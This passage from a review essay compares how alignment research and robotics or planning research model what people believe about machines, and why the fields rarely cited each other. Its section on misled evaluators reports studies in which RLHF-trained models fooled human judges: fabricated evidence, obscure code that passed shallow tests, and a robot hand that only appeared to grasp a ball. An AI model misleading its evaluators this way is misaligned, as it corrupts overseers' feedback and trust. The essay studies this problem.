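Twelve real people then played a moon-landing game, with 45 attempts under ordinary controls and 45 with assistance. They crashed often under ordinary controls. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and it altered their commands so that the lander would do what they seemed to expect. With assistance, they landed far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the program replaced the players' actual commands with the ones they seemed to intend.

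It is less certain that the players held a false belief. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander may be easier for anyone to fly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine also suggest that people may know how a system behaves but only be able to plan with a simplified version of it. They found that each player's own attempts led to the same inferred belief as the pooled attempts of earlier players. This may be because the players shared a misconception, or because the game was too fast for them. A third condition that slowed the lander without modelling anyone's beliefs would have helped distinguish these explanations.

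### Simulated evaluators

Alignment researchers have also used simulated people to test methods that require information about a person's beliefs. In small simulations by Lang and colleagues, standard RLHF and a program given the belief matrix learned from the same simulated evaluator. The program with the matrix found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF never found it.

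Two of those three successes were in a task where the evaluator's choices determine the true values, so the theory predicts success. The other task leaves the values ambiguous. There, the program with the matrix kept hiding errors in one version and found the best policy in the other, a success that Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The experiment therefore supports the theory of when a belief model helps, but it does not justify expecting the same success rate of three out of four elsewhere.

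The evaluator also undervalued the best policy, by 5.4 on average in the lucky case. A developer who asked this evaluator to compare the two programs would have preferred the standard one, because that program had learned to maximise the evaluator's opinion. An experiment on belief-aware training therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the evaluator.

Both programs learned from exact choice probabilities, as if the evaluator had made unlimited comparisons, and the matrix was exactly right. With real evaluators, the number of comparisons would be limited and the matrix would contain some error.

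### Evaluators misled in practice

A training method can exploit human mistakes without a theory of human beliefs. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of RLHF in which about 900 choices between video clips, taking less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The post is also the original account of the simulated hand that moved between the camera and a ball so that it only seemed to grasp the ball.

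OpenAI did not report how often the hand fooled people, so the case shows only that this can happen. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The lines gave the evaluators better information but did not change the training method's assumptions about the evaluators. This kind of fix is simple and probably better than trying to model a misperception, but developers have to notice the problem first.

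*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this kind of training affects people's judgement. The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs, with 250 questions for each task. The evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward predictors, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

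| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were correct only slightly more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

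Lang and colleagues' definitions apply to these figures if a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The overestimation error is then the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and the underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. Their sum is the evaluators' error rate, and overestimation minus underestimation is the approval rate minus the share of outputs that are correct. For programs, both the sum and the difference rose by about 14 points, ignoring the small change in correctness, so nearly all of the change was overestimation. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation when the trained model is compared with the model before training.

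The trained models misled people in several ways. In the question-answering task, they argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, their code was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The wrong program from before training passed 58.3%, but its faults were much easier to spot.

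Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540, so they had not become careless. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which shows that the flawed reward was an important cause.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available instead of having people provide the reward. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). The rule was in effect a small model of an evaluator, and training with it produced programs that would fool evaluators.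 Alignment researchers who build more detailed models of what people believe risk the same result if they reward a system for matching those beliefs instead of using the beliefs to work out what people want.

The evaluators could see the whole passage or program but didn't have the time or skill to check everything. Their situation resembles Lang and Forré's feature beliefs more than the hidden log entries in the earlier theory. Lang and Forré's suggestion to train the reward predictor only on what the evaluator saw would change nothing here, because nothing was hidden.

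Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small program designed to detect bad behaviour from a network's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. This result is relevant to Lang and Forré's more ambitious proposal, which depends on a network's activations registering flaws that the evaluator missed. One probe on a small model is only weak evidence against the proposal, but it suggests that such signals may be hard to find when misleading behaviour arises by accident.

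### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 study had about seven billion parameters each and are now well out of date, but later research has looked for similar effects in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses that received a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. These counts measure what the model wrote, not whether readers came away with false beliefs, which Wen and colleagues' design tests more directly.

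*RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem Lang and colleagues described applies to what evaluators cannot predict as well as what they cannot see. Someone who rates a shopping assistant's advice before buying the product has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The paper proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback. Like OpenAI's white lines, this gives evaluators better information instead of modelling their mistakes.

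*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) comes much closer to planning research. It proposes that people judge an action by what they think the machine can do next. Suppose one clip ends with a walking robot on a narrow ledge, two steps from its goal, and another ends with it on a wide path, six steps away. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 20 for a fall. An evaluator who thinks the robot never falls will value the ledge at −2 and the path at −6, and prefer the ledge. One who thinks it has a 30% chance of falling off the ledge will value the ledge at −8 and prefer the path. If the robot really does fall that often, the first evaluator's feedback will train it to take a route it can't walk reliably.

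To test this, the researchers primed people to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities, and found a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred. In separate simulations, the researchers controlled the evaluator's beliefs directly, and training usually worked best when those beliefs were closest to the theory's ideal. The human study is important because the researchers manipulated beliefs about the machine itself, which planning researchers would describe as part of P, the person's model of the robot. The study shows that such beliefs affect the feedback RLHF relies on, but not that a training program could infer and correct for them.

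Correcting people's beliefs may be difficult too. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a language model's response to it. Most of the ways models objected to false statements did not reliably make clear to readers that the statements were inaccurate. The beliefs in this study were about the world, not the language model, but model reconciliation also depends on corrections changing what people believe. Its algorithms assume this happens whenever a robot states a correction. That assumption was reasonable when Chakraborti and colleagues marked corrections on a map, but it may fail when a correction is one sentence in several paragraphs of polite text.

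### Comparing the designs

The experiments differ most in how the researchers knew what people believed, and in whether they also tested a machine that ignored those beliefs.

| Experiment | People | Source of the beliefs | Comparison that ignored the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea orders with a robot | 18 | Assumed by the motion planner | Yes, the standard planner |
| Cross-training | 36 | Not measured, only the actions people wanted | No, neither robot modelled beliefs about itself |
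| Judging routes on a map | 27 | Supplied by the researchers | No |
| Learning rewards from scrambled buttons | None | Inferred from behaviour, then checked | Yes, standard inverse reinforcement learning |
| Moon-landing game | 12 | Inferred from play, impossible to check | Yes, ordinary controls |
| Software installation | None | Written into the simulation | Yes, standard RLHF |
| Judging answers and programs | 45 | Only confidence in each output | Every version ignored them |

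The experiments that most clearly isolate the effect of a belief model involve no people. In the experiments with people, something else usually changed too, such as the lander's speed or the choice of an unusually confusing movement. Effect sizes also cannot be compared across fields, because the 33% in robotics is a saving in time, while the 14-point rise in approval is a sign of failure.

Hardly any of this research tests one field's method on another field's problem. Reddy, Dragan and Levine applied their assisted-control method to reward learning, and Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their planning algorithm with a version of inverse reward design, but both tests used simulations. None of the experiments gave RLHF evaluators a model-reconciliation explanation before they graded anything, or used a belief matrix to interpret feedback from people watching a robot.

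Wen and colleagues' programming task would be a practical place to start. Researchers could tell half of the evaluators that the model's programs tend to pass simple tests and fail on large inputs, which would correct their beliefs about the model. They could leave the other half uninformed and adjust that group's verdicts afterwards, using an estimate of which faults the evaluators usually miss. The full set of tests shows which programs are correct, so researchers could use it to compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

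## Why the fields stayed apart

Researchers have rarely tried one field's method on another field's problem, and the alignment papers on evaluators' beliefs do not cite the planning papers on beliefs about robots. Possible reasons include differences in vocabulary, conferences, mathematics, machines and motives, and the habit of publishing on forums. Several of these probably contributed, so the best way to judge each one is to ask what else would be true if it mattered.

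### Separate discoveries are common

Unsurprisingly, several groups reached similar ideas separately. Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further in 1961 and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. By the 2010s, researchers in all these fields knew Bayes' rule and the standard formula for noisy choices, and they were building machines that people had to instruct or judge.

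Merton's idea is hard to test. Historians usually know who made a discovery, but, as he pointed out, they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. A list of known cases can also miss people who had the same idea but named it differently, as may have happened with research on what people believe about machines.

It is harder to explain why the separation lasted. Model reconciliation had been public for eight years when Lang and Forré published their theory of evaluators' beliefs. In a well-studied parallel from medicine, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that one group of papers showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, often have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had published the obvious inference that fish oil might help these patients, and a clinical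 trial two years later found that it did.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, listed seven such cases, although in two of them the separate groups of papers already referred to each other. They blamed specialisation. When a field's literature grows too large to read, the field splits, and the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950. This could explain how researchers miss related work without being careless or hostile, but not why planning researchers eventually cited alignment research while the alignment papers on evaluators' beliefs did not cite planning research.

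Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote software to find missed connections. It compares the titles of two groups of papers and lists the words they share, ignoring about 5,000 uninformative ones. This can work in medicine, where "blood viscosity" appears in both groups. It would not have connected *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* with *When Your AIs Deceive You*, because their titles share no words.

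### Different words for similar things

If vocabulary kept the fields apart, researchers should overlook work described in unfamiliar terms and find it more easily once they adopt those terms. There was plenty of unfamiliar vocabulary. Tulli and colleagues, who are planning researchers, list "human-centered", "human-compatible", "human-in-the-loop" and "human-aware" AI as labels that might bewilder a newcomer, and say that particular communities came to prefer some of them. They use "human-aware" for research like their own and associate "human-compatible" with AI safety.

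A word with several meanings causes a different problem, because a search for it also returns unrelated work. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), "alignment" means similarity between the ways two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, represent the world. The paper reports that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study this similarity but share little knowledge, so they duplicate one another's work. Planning researchers and roboticists also had trouble with the several meanings of "legible" and "predictable".

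In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of jargon in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They counted a word as specialised if it was much more closely associated with one subfield than with writing in general. For about 4,400 common words, they also used a language model to sort each word's uses into separate meanings. "Bias", for example, can mean a voltage in electronics and a preference in psychology. They then compared the amount of jargon in each abstract with the citations it received over the next five years.

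The two kinds of jargon had different effects in computer science. According to their regression, an abstract with ten more specialised words per hundred would have about 8% fewer citations. Ten more common words with specialised meanings would go with about 7% *more*. Both kinds went with a narrower range of citing fields, which Lucy and colleagues scored as

(share of all subfields that cite the abstract) × (how evenly they cite it) × (how different they are from one another).

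Ten more specialised words per hundred lowered this score by about 0.012, and ten more specialised meanings lowered it by about 0.011. An abstract cited equally often by ten of the 293 subfields, with an average difference of 0.5 between them, would score 0.017, and losing the citations from seven of those ten would lower its score by about 0.012.

Computer scientists who give ordinary words such as "alignment", "legible" and "explicable" a specialised meaning may therefore lose readers in other fields without their total citations falling. But Lucy and colleagues analysed single words, and many of the important terms here are phrases, such as "model reconciliation" and "reward function".

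Studies of individual fields have linked jargon to fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles on cave research, which draws on many disciplines, and found that those with more jargon in the title and abstract were cited less. In philosophy, Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, estimated that simpler titles were associated with 0.92 more citations after ten years, compared with an average of 6.45 citations for papers of that age.

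None of these studies shows that jargon causes the loss. Lucy and colleagues describe their results as associations. A highly specialised paper will contain more jargon and may also interest outsiders less, however it is written. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) compared the phrases that different fields used in papers from the JSTOR archive, and found that communication was less efficient between fields further apart in the citation network. This could be because people don't cite what they can't follow, or because groups that ignore each other develop their own ways of writing.

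There is good evidence that jargon is a barrier in science generally, but the evidence that it separated these fields is circumstantial. The best evidence comes from Mechergui and Sreedharan, two planning researchers who used alignment's vocabulary and cited its papers. Even this is ambiguous, because they presumably read some alignment research before borrowing its terms.

### Conferences and reviewers

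Planning and robotics were strongly connected in the early days of AI but "became mostly disconnected later on", according to Malik Ghallab, Hawes and colleagues, who organised a seminar on the two fields in 2017. Ghallab had worked in both fields and had co-supervised Devin's thesis on robots that reason about a partner's beliefs.

The two communities have tried to reconnect. ICAPS, the planning conference, has held a workshop on planning and robotics every year since 2013, according to its *Final Call for Papers* (2024), which lists human-aware planning among the topics. ICAPS's *Deadline Extension* (2025) for the same workshop still mentioned numerous obstacles to using planning methods in robotics, many of which roboticists had overcome with their own solutions. The fields had evidently not merged after more than a decade of shared meetings.

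Separate conferences probably made researchers less likely to cite work from other fields, but they do not seem to have been the main barrier. Researchers who attended another field's conferences did not always cite more of its work. The Arizona group, for example, presented explicability at a robotics conference in 2017, but its paper on model reconciliation that year cited nothing on legible motion.

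Reviewers may matter more than audiences. A reviewer who knows planning research might ask an alignment researcher to compare a belief matrix with a person's model of a robot, while a reviewer from alignment might not know to ask. This is plausible conjecture, but NeurIPS, where the belief-matrix paper appeared, publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so it would be fairly easy to look for such requests.

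### Plans, motion and rewards

Researchers can also find another field's work hard to use because it relies on different mathematics. Planners and roboticists openly disagreed about how much to rely on models. In the report of the 2017 seminar, *Planning and Robotics*, Gal Kaminka recalls a time when planners relied on models of how the world behaves, while mainstream roboticists had just taken up machines that react directly to what they sense. The roboticists emphasised "throwing away models (and therefore planning)", or at least giving planning a much smaller role. Philip Agre and David Chapman had built a successful game-playing program without a planner. Many people in both fields concluded that planning suited static environments and robotics suited changing ones, so the gap between the fields seemed justified.

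A theory of what someone believes about a robot needs a model of the robot. Planning researchers already had one that they could copy and alter. Roboticists who had given up explicit models would have had to reintroduce them first. Those who worked on legible motion did so using costs and probabilities rather than lists of facts.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment* uses symbolic plans and does not cite Reddy, Dragan and Levine's 2018 work on people who misunderstand a machine's controls. Their *Expectation Alignment*, which uses reward functions, does cite it. This difference would fit the idea that researchers tend to read work that uses mathematics like their own, since a method that infers false beliefs from rewards is much easier to use in a theory about rewards. But Mechergui and Sreedharan may simply have found the 2018 paper after writing *Goal Alignment*.

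Different mathematics made the work harder to transfer, and the evidence for this is better than for most of the other causes. But it did not stop researchers who were looking for connections. In their 2018 review, Chakraborti and colleagues translated the mathematics of legible motion into planning terms without much difficulty. Ramírez and Geffner noticed that their symbolic method addressed the same problem as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's probabilistic one.

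### Robots and language models

The fields may also have stayed apart because planners and roboticists mostly studied robots, whereas recent alignment researchers have been more concerned with language models. If so, researchers who studied robots should have stayed in contact across fields, and the gap should have widened as language models became more important.

Dragan's career fits the first prediction, because she worked on robots before and during her work on alignment. OpenAI's robot hand, which only seemed to grasp a ball, fits it less well, because both later papers on evaluators' beliefs discuss the hand but neither cites robotics research on how people interpret a robot's movements.

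The second prediction is hard to test. Almost all of Lang and Forré's references date from 2016 or later, when language models were becoming more important, but they may simply have preferred recent work. A better test would take alignment papers from the same year and compare how often those about robots and those about language models cite robotics. Without that comparison, the shift from robots to language models is only a possible reason the fields stayed apart.

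### Motives, money and incentives

People who study the same problem for different reasons may not see themselves as colleagues, as Roytburg and Miller argue about AI safety and AI ethics. They trace much of AI safety to concern about human extinction and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. AI ethics developed from concern about present harms such as discrimination. Some ethics researchers think focusing on speculative risks diverts attention and money from people who are already being harmed. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

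Roytburg and Miller suggest that these disagreements underlie the separation they measured, but they did not test this. They also found that 51% of the researchers with at least two papers in their sample used terms from both safety and ethics. Many researchers evidently work across both subjects, though most collaborations stay within one.

The papers on beliefs about machines show no sign of a similar quarrel between planning and alignment researchers. Mechergui and Sreedharan criticise inverse reward design for technical reasons, not for addressing the wrong risks. Funding may have helped keep the fields apart, since the US Office of Naval Research funded the Arizona group's early work on human-robot teams, while effective altruism had a strong influence on AI safety. But this is conjecture, because a funder can support research without choosing what the researchers read, and nobody seems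 to have compared the funding of these papers with their citations.

Incentives offer a more specific explanation. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes in a blog post that when machine-learning researchers presented human needs as a new frontier, many researchers in human-computer interaction were left to "stew about wheels being reinvented". She says some founded centres for human-centred AI so that nobody would overlook them, and others moved their research towards AI. In the comments, one reader quoted a paper that says researchers have spent over 40 years trying to fit technology to people and suggests, "Perhaps we don't need the word 'alignment' at all."

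Hullman has some sympathy with this complaint, but she doubts that machine-learning researchers have much reason to act on it. Work across disciplines is slow and messy, and machine learning is moving quickly. HCI researchers could help design the comparisons used in RLHF, for example, but machine-learning researchers could probably work this out themselves, and the best advice might come from psychophysics or decision science. She compares HCI researchers to a statistician whose most useful advice is to collect different data, when the client only wanted help analysing the data they had.

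Hullman concludes that anyone who wants to change a field must first learn how its members think. An HCI researcher who wants to improve alignment, for example, may have to become a machine-learning researcher for a while. If she is right, outsiders will do most of the connecting between fields, which fits the citation record unusually well. Planning researchers adopted alignment's problems and vocabulary and compared their methods with alignment's, while the two alignment papers did nothing similar with planning. But Hullman was writing about HCI, and nobody has asked the planning researchers whether this was their reason.

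### Preprints and forums

Alignment researchers publish a lot of work as preprints, company reports and forum posts. If this kept the fields apart, we would expect academics to miss alignment ideas that never appeared at a conference, and alignment researchers who skip peer review to miss academic work that a reviewer would have pointed out.

An AI researcher in industry made the second complaint on a forum that alignment researchers use. The researcher had searched for academic work related to four alignment topics and concluded that preprints often failed to cite relevant, peer-reviewed research that used other terms. For example, a preprint proposing AI safety through debate, in which two systems argue and a person judges them, did not mention some twenty years of formal research on argument between software agents. The researcher thought that some authors were unaware of such work, some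 left it out deliberately, and others knew of it but did not look closely. A reader suggested that academics and alignment researchers might also distrust each other.

This is useful testimony, but the researcher chose the examples and did not count how often the problem occurred. The researcher also praised a preprint on cooperation between AI systems for covering earlier research well, so work published without peer review does not necessarily neglect earlier research. The post did not cover planning research or eliciting latent knowledge, the alignment topic closest to evaluators' beliefs.

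The belief-matrix paper passed peer review at NeurIPS without citing any planning research on what people believe about machines. Neither of Mechergui and Sreedharan's papers cites the online report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. That fits the idea that academics miss work published outside conferences, but *Goal Alignment* does cite a 2018 preprint, the research agenda by Jan Leike and others. Informal publishing may have contributed to the separation, but the evidence is weak.

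People who complain about missing citations also have a stake in the dispute. Merton observed that scientists are distressed to learn that someone else has already made their discovery, and that those who claim not to care about priority have often fought over it. Researchers whose field has been overlooked may overestimate how much work was duplicated, and those accused of overlooking it have reasons to underestimate it.

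### Were they asking different questions?

A much simpler explanation may be that the researchers were working on different problems and had no need to cite one another. A reader of the forum post made a similar argument, writing that psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, but that not every paper on human psychology needs a paragraph about mice. For work that resembles engineering, the reader thought the useful question was which earlier solutions a new one should be compared with.

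The researcher replied that authors need not cite everything, but should at least search similar keywords for closely related work. This advice is reasonable, but works only if the related work uses similar keywords. A search for "reward learning" and "partial observability" would probably not find a paper about a robot explaining its route.

A reader of Hullman's post made a related argument about HCI. Many alignment researchers worry that a powerful system could develop its own goal and manipulate people to achieve it, and a better user interface might do nothing to prevent this. Hullman agreed that the two fields approach their problems very differently, and thought this was inevitable when they shared an aim as broad as making technology serve human values.

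The definitions support this explanation up to a point. The best-known planning theory is about what a robot will do and can do, while the belief matrix is about what has already happened. An alignment researcher interpreting an evaluator's grades could reasonably have read about model reconciliation and decided not to use it. The difference could also explain why planning research cites alignment research more than the reverse. Planning researchers who applied their methods to misspecified objectives had to say where that problem came from, but alignment researchers could describe an evaluator's beliefs without mentioning robots.

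But this can't be the whole explanation, because citations are often missing even where the problems are closest. The belief-matrix paper doesn't cite the work on Leonardo or the Toulouse research on absent partners, and *Goal Alignment* doesn't cite Reddy, Dragan and Levine. Lang and Forré cited papers on assistance that didn't address exactly the same question as theirs, but not the planning research on beliefs about machines, which was at least as relevant.

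Researchers can also learn from work on a different question, as with the medical papers on Raynaud's disease and fish oil. Planning researchers studied what people believe about a machine's abilities, and alignment researchers studied how people's beliefs about what happened affect the grades they give. These two bodies of work fit together because beliefs about a machine's abilities affect what people think it has done. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* made part of this connection in 2025 with its experiment on beliefs about an agent's abilities.

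## What the separation cost

Researchers who ignore another field's work on what evaluators believe may repeat it, reach a result years late or miss it altogether. Only losses of this kind count as effects of the separation. A developer who ignores an evaluator's beliefs may train a system to do the wrong thing, and experiments on misled evaluators have measured this kind of harm, but it is a different problem. Lang and colleagues modelled the evaluator's beliefs in detail without citing planning research on the subject, so a team can avoid the developer's mistake and still lose something by not reading more widely.

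The most useful test cases are two papers that carried tools from one field to another, because they show what a connection can produce.

### Goal alignment

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan combined alignment's problem of incomplete objectives with planning's model of what the user believes about the robot. They called these "disparate research areas" in the 2023 abstract. In the 2024 version, they dropped that phrase from the abstract but added a credit in the text to Devin and Alami's work on theory of mind.

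By the paper's definition, a stated goal is misaligned if some plan that works for the robot achieves the stated goal but not the user's true goal. Misalignment therefore depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as on what the user said. "Make tea" is misaligned in a kitchen with poor leaves within reach, but not in one that has only good leaves. A single plan that misses the true goal is enough for misalignment, even if the plan is so wasteful that no sensible planner would choose it.

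Asking users whether they have left anything out is unlikely to help. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to specify tea made with water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. People can, however, say whether they would mind tea made without water. The robot therefore simulates the user's advice in P, the person's model of the robot, and considers asking about the facts in the final state. The algorithm works as follows:

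1. If the robot cannot achieve the stated goal, give up.
2. If the robot can bring about every fact in the simulated final state, do so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, rank the facts that the user did not mention by how useful it would be to ask about each one, and start at the top.
4. If the user wants the fact, add it to the goal, and give up if the robot can no longer achieve that goal. If the user doesn't want it, drop it, and stop asking if the robot can achieve everything that remains.

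A question is useful if the answer would settle whether the robot can do what the user wants. If p is the probability that the user wants a fact, the value of asking about it is

p × V(yes) + (1 − p) × V(no),

where V(yes) and V(no) estimate how settled the matter would be after each answer. In the tea example, the only expected fact that the robot can't bring about is having used the ladder. A yes would make the task impossible and a no would make everything else achievable, so this question has the highest possible value, 1. Asking about any other fact has a value equal to the probability that the user cares about using the ladder.

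That should put the ladder first, but the software needed 4.2 questions on average and as many as 8. This is probably because the cost formula gives using the ladder a weight of 1. If the software treats this weight as a probability, every question has the same value. Asking about the eight facts in random order would take 4.5 questions on average to get to the ladder, so the ranking seems to have helped very little here.

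Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the algorithm on 25 problems from planning competitions. They deleted one fact from each goal to create the stated goal, and created P by randomly deleting preconditions and delete effects from the robot's model. In 13 problems the simulated user had no questions to answer, because the robot could bring about everything the user expected. In the other 12 the user answered fewer questions than there were facts to ask about. The questions covered about 90% of the facts across the five block-stacking problems, and in one problem about a planetary rover the user answered an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55.

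The comparison was with a program that asks about every fact. A fairer comparison would have been with a program that asks in random order but stops under the same conditions, since the second step alone accounts for all 13 problems without questions.

The combination still adds something new. Explicable planning takes the goal as given, and assistance games take the person's knowledge of the robot as given. Mechergui and Sreedharan needed an idea from each field to drop both assumptions. For the resulting problem, they proved that deciding whether a given number of questions is enough is at least as hard as classical planning. The proof gives the user an imaginary action that achieves the goal in one step, so the advice reveals the goal but the robot still has to find a real plan.

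### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan extended the approach to reward functions in *Expectation Alignment* (NeurIPS 2024). In their model, the user has expectations about how often the robot will visit certain states, with later visits counting for less. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a number from 0 to 1. "Stay out of the puddle" means that the frequency of puddle states equals 0, and "reach the charger" means that the frequency of the charger state is greater than 0.

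A reward function is good enough from the user's point of view if every policy they think the robot might choose meets their expectations in P. It is misspecified if it meets this condition but some policy that is optimal in the robot's own model breaks an expectation. This definition is less strict than the one for goals, because a wasteful policy that the robot would never choose doesn't count against the reward function.

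Their first theorem is that sometimes no reward function is right in both models, and the proof uses the supervisor who has mixed up two switches. Suppose the left switch is really the safe one. To make the robot safe in P, the supervisor has to give a higher reward for pressing the right switch, which sends the real robot to the unsafe state. A reward function that favoured the left switch would work in reality, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake.

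The proof depends on attaching the rewards to the switches. The robot cannot act in either end state, so in this formulation it earns nothing there. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, one reward function would work in both models. The supervisor would expect the robot to press the right-hand switch. The robot would press the left-hand one instead, but it would still end up safe. The theorem is most relevant when people reward the means as well as the end, and Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people write their intended solution into reward functions. But the theorem does not prevent inverse reward design from working in the lava example, where a penalty for lava is correct whether or not lava is nearby.

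Their algorithm finds the policies that are optimal in P for the user's reward function. The user might want the robot to avoid the states that none of these policies visit and to reach the states that all of them visit. The algorithm then looks for a policy in the robot's own model that satisfies all of these possible preferences. If there isn't one, it asks about the states that prevent it.

For example, a supervisor who believes a robot can open the door to corridor A might reward it for reaching the far end of a building. The robot can't open the door, so it can only get there through corridor B. In P, every optimal route goes through A and none goes through B. The robot therefore has to find out whether the supervisor needs it to pass through A and whether it must stay out of B. If both answers are no, it takes B.

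The simulation used five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the four sizes.

| Grid world | The simulated user's mistake | Questions asked by the new program | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 2.2 to 14.25 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
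| Obstacles | Wrong about the obstacles | 2.4 to 11.75 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Four rooms | Thinks the robot can't use some doors | 1.4 to 4.44 | 1 to 1.42 |
| Puddle | Wrong about where the terrain types are | 2.44 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Maze | Wrong about which paths are open | 1.66 to 7.5 | 1 to 1.46 |

The new program broke no expectations because it is designed to keep posing questions until it finds a policy that meets every expectation or establishes that none exists. It needed few questions relative to the number of states, which was 144 in the largest grids. It took up to about four minutes per problem, while the modified inverse reward design took less than a second. A third method, which queries users about side effects, solved no problems within 30 minutes.

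These figures are limited evidence for the value of combining fields. Mechergui and Sreedharan replaced the central inference in inverse reward design with their own lists of possible goals and dangers, derived from P. Their modified version gave the possible goals high rewards and the possible dangers negative ones, and it couldn't ask questions. Both programs therefore used a model of the user's beliefs, and the main difference was that only one could check its guesses by asking questions. The experiment would also have needed to include the original method to estimate what alignment researchers had lost by not using P. Both programs received an exact P, and the simulated users always answered correctly. Rewards also depended only on states, so the problem with the switches could not arise in the form used in the proof.

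### How long ideas took to cross

Another way to estimate the cost is to see how long each idea took to appear in a second field.

| Idea | Earlier statement | Later counterpart | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person believes about events they couldn't fully see | Leonardo's two sets of records, robotics, 2009 | Belief matrix, alignment, 2024 | 15 |
| Behaviour that an observer would expect for a known goal | Predictable motion, robotics, 2013 | Explicable plans, planning, 2017 | 4 |
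| Working out an objective that the user hasn't fully stated | Assistance games, alignment, 2016 | Goal alignment, planning, 2023 | 7 |
| What a person thinks a machine's actions do | Model reconciliation, planning, 2017 | Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method, robotics and alignment, 2018 | 1 |
| Learning rewards from someone who misunderstands how actions work | Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method, robotics and alignment, 2018 | Gong and Zhang's method, planning, 2020 | 2 |
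| How beliefs about a machine's abilities affect people's judgements of it | Model reconciliation, planning, 2017 | *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, alignment, 2025 | 8 |

These gaps separate similar ideas, and the later ones were not necessarily rediscoveries. Mechergui and Sreedharan, for example, cite assistance games and wanted to build on them. The starting dates are also debatable. Emmons and colleagues trace assistance games partly to a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and others on helping someone whose goal is hidden. Counting from that paper would make the third gap nine years.

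A gap can have causes other than the separation between fields. In 2009 nobody needed a theory of what RLHF evaluators believe. OpenAI described its early version of RLHF in 2017, and counting from then reduces the longest gap from 15 years to 7. The two shortest gaps involve beliefs about what actions do, and Dragan and Zhang, who worked across fields, helped to close them. This is consistent with personal connections shortening the gaps, but six hand-picked examples are too few to show it.

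### What happened to the bridging papers

If the lack of a connection had been holding researchers back, they would probably have used the connection once it existed. The clearest follow-up is *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025). Sreedharan co-wrote it, so it is evidence that the work continued, but not that it spread to a new group.

The paper relaxes the assumption that the robot knows P exactly. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They may well want to see the river and the centre, but have no reason to say so because they think every route goes that way. Tulli and colleagues use the term "bottleneck" for a state that every successful route must pass through. The robot looks for bottlenecks in a set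 of models the tourist might have, and asks about those its own route would miss.

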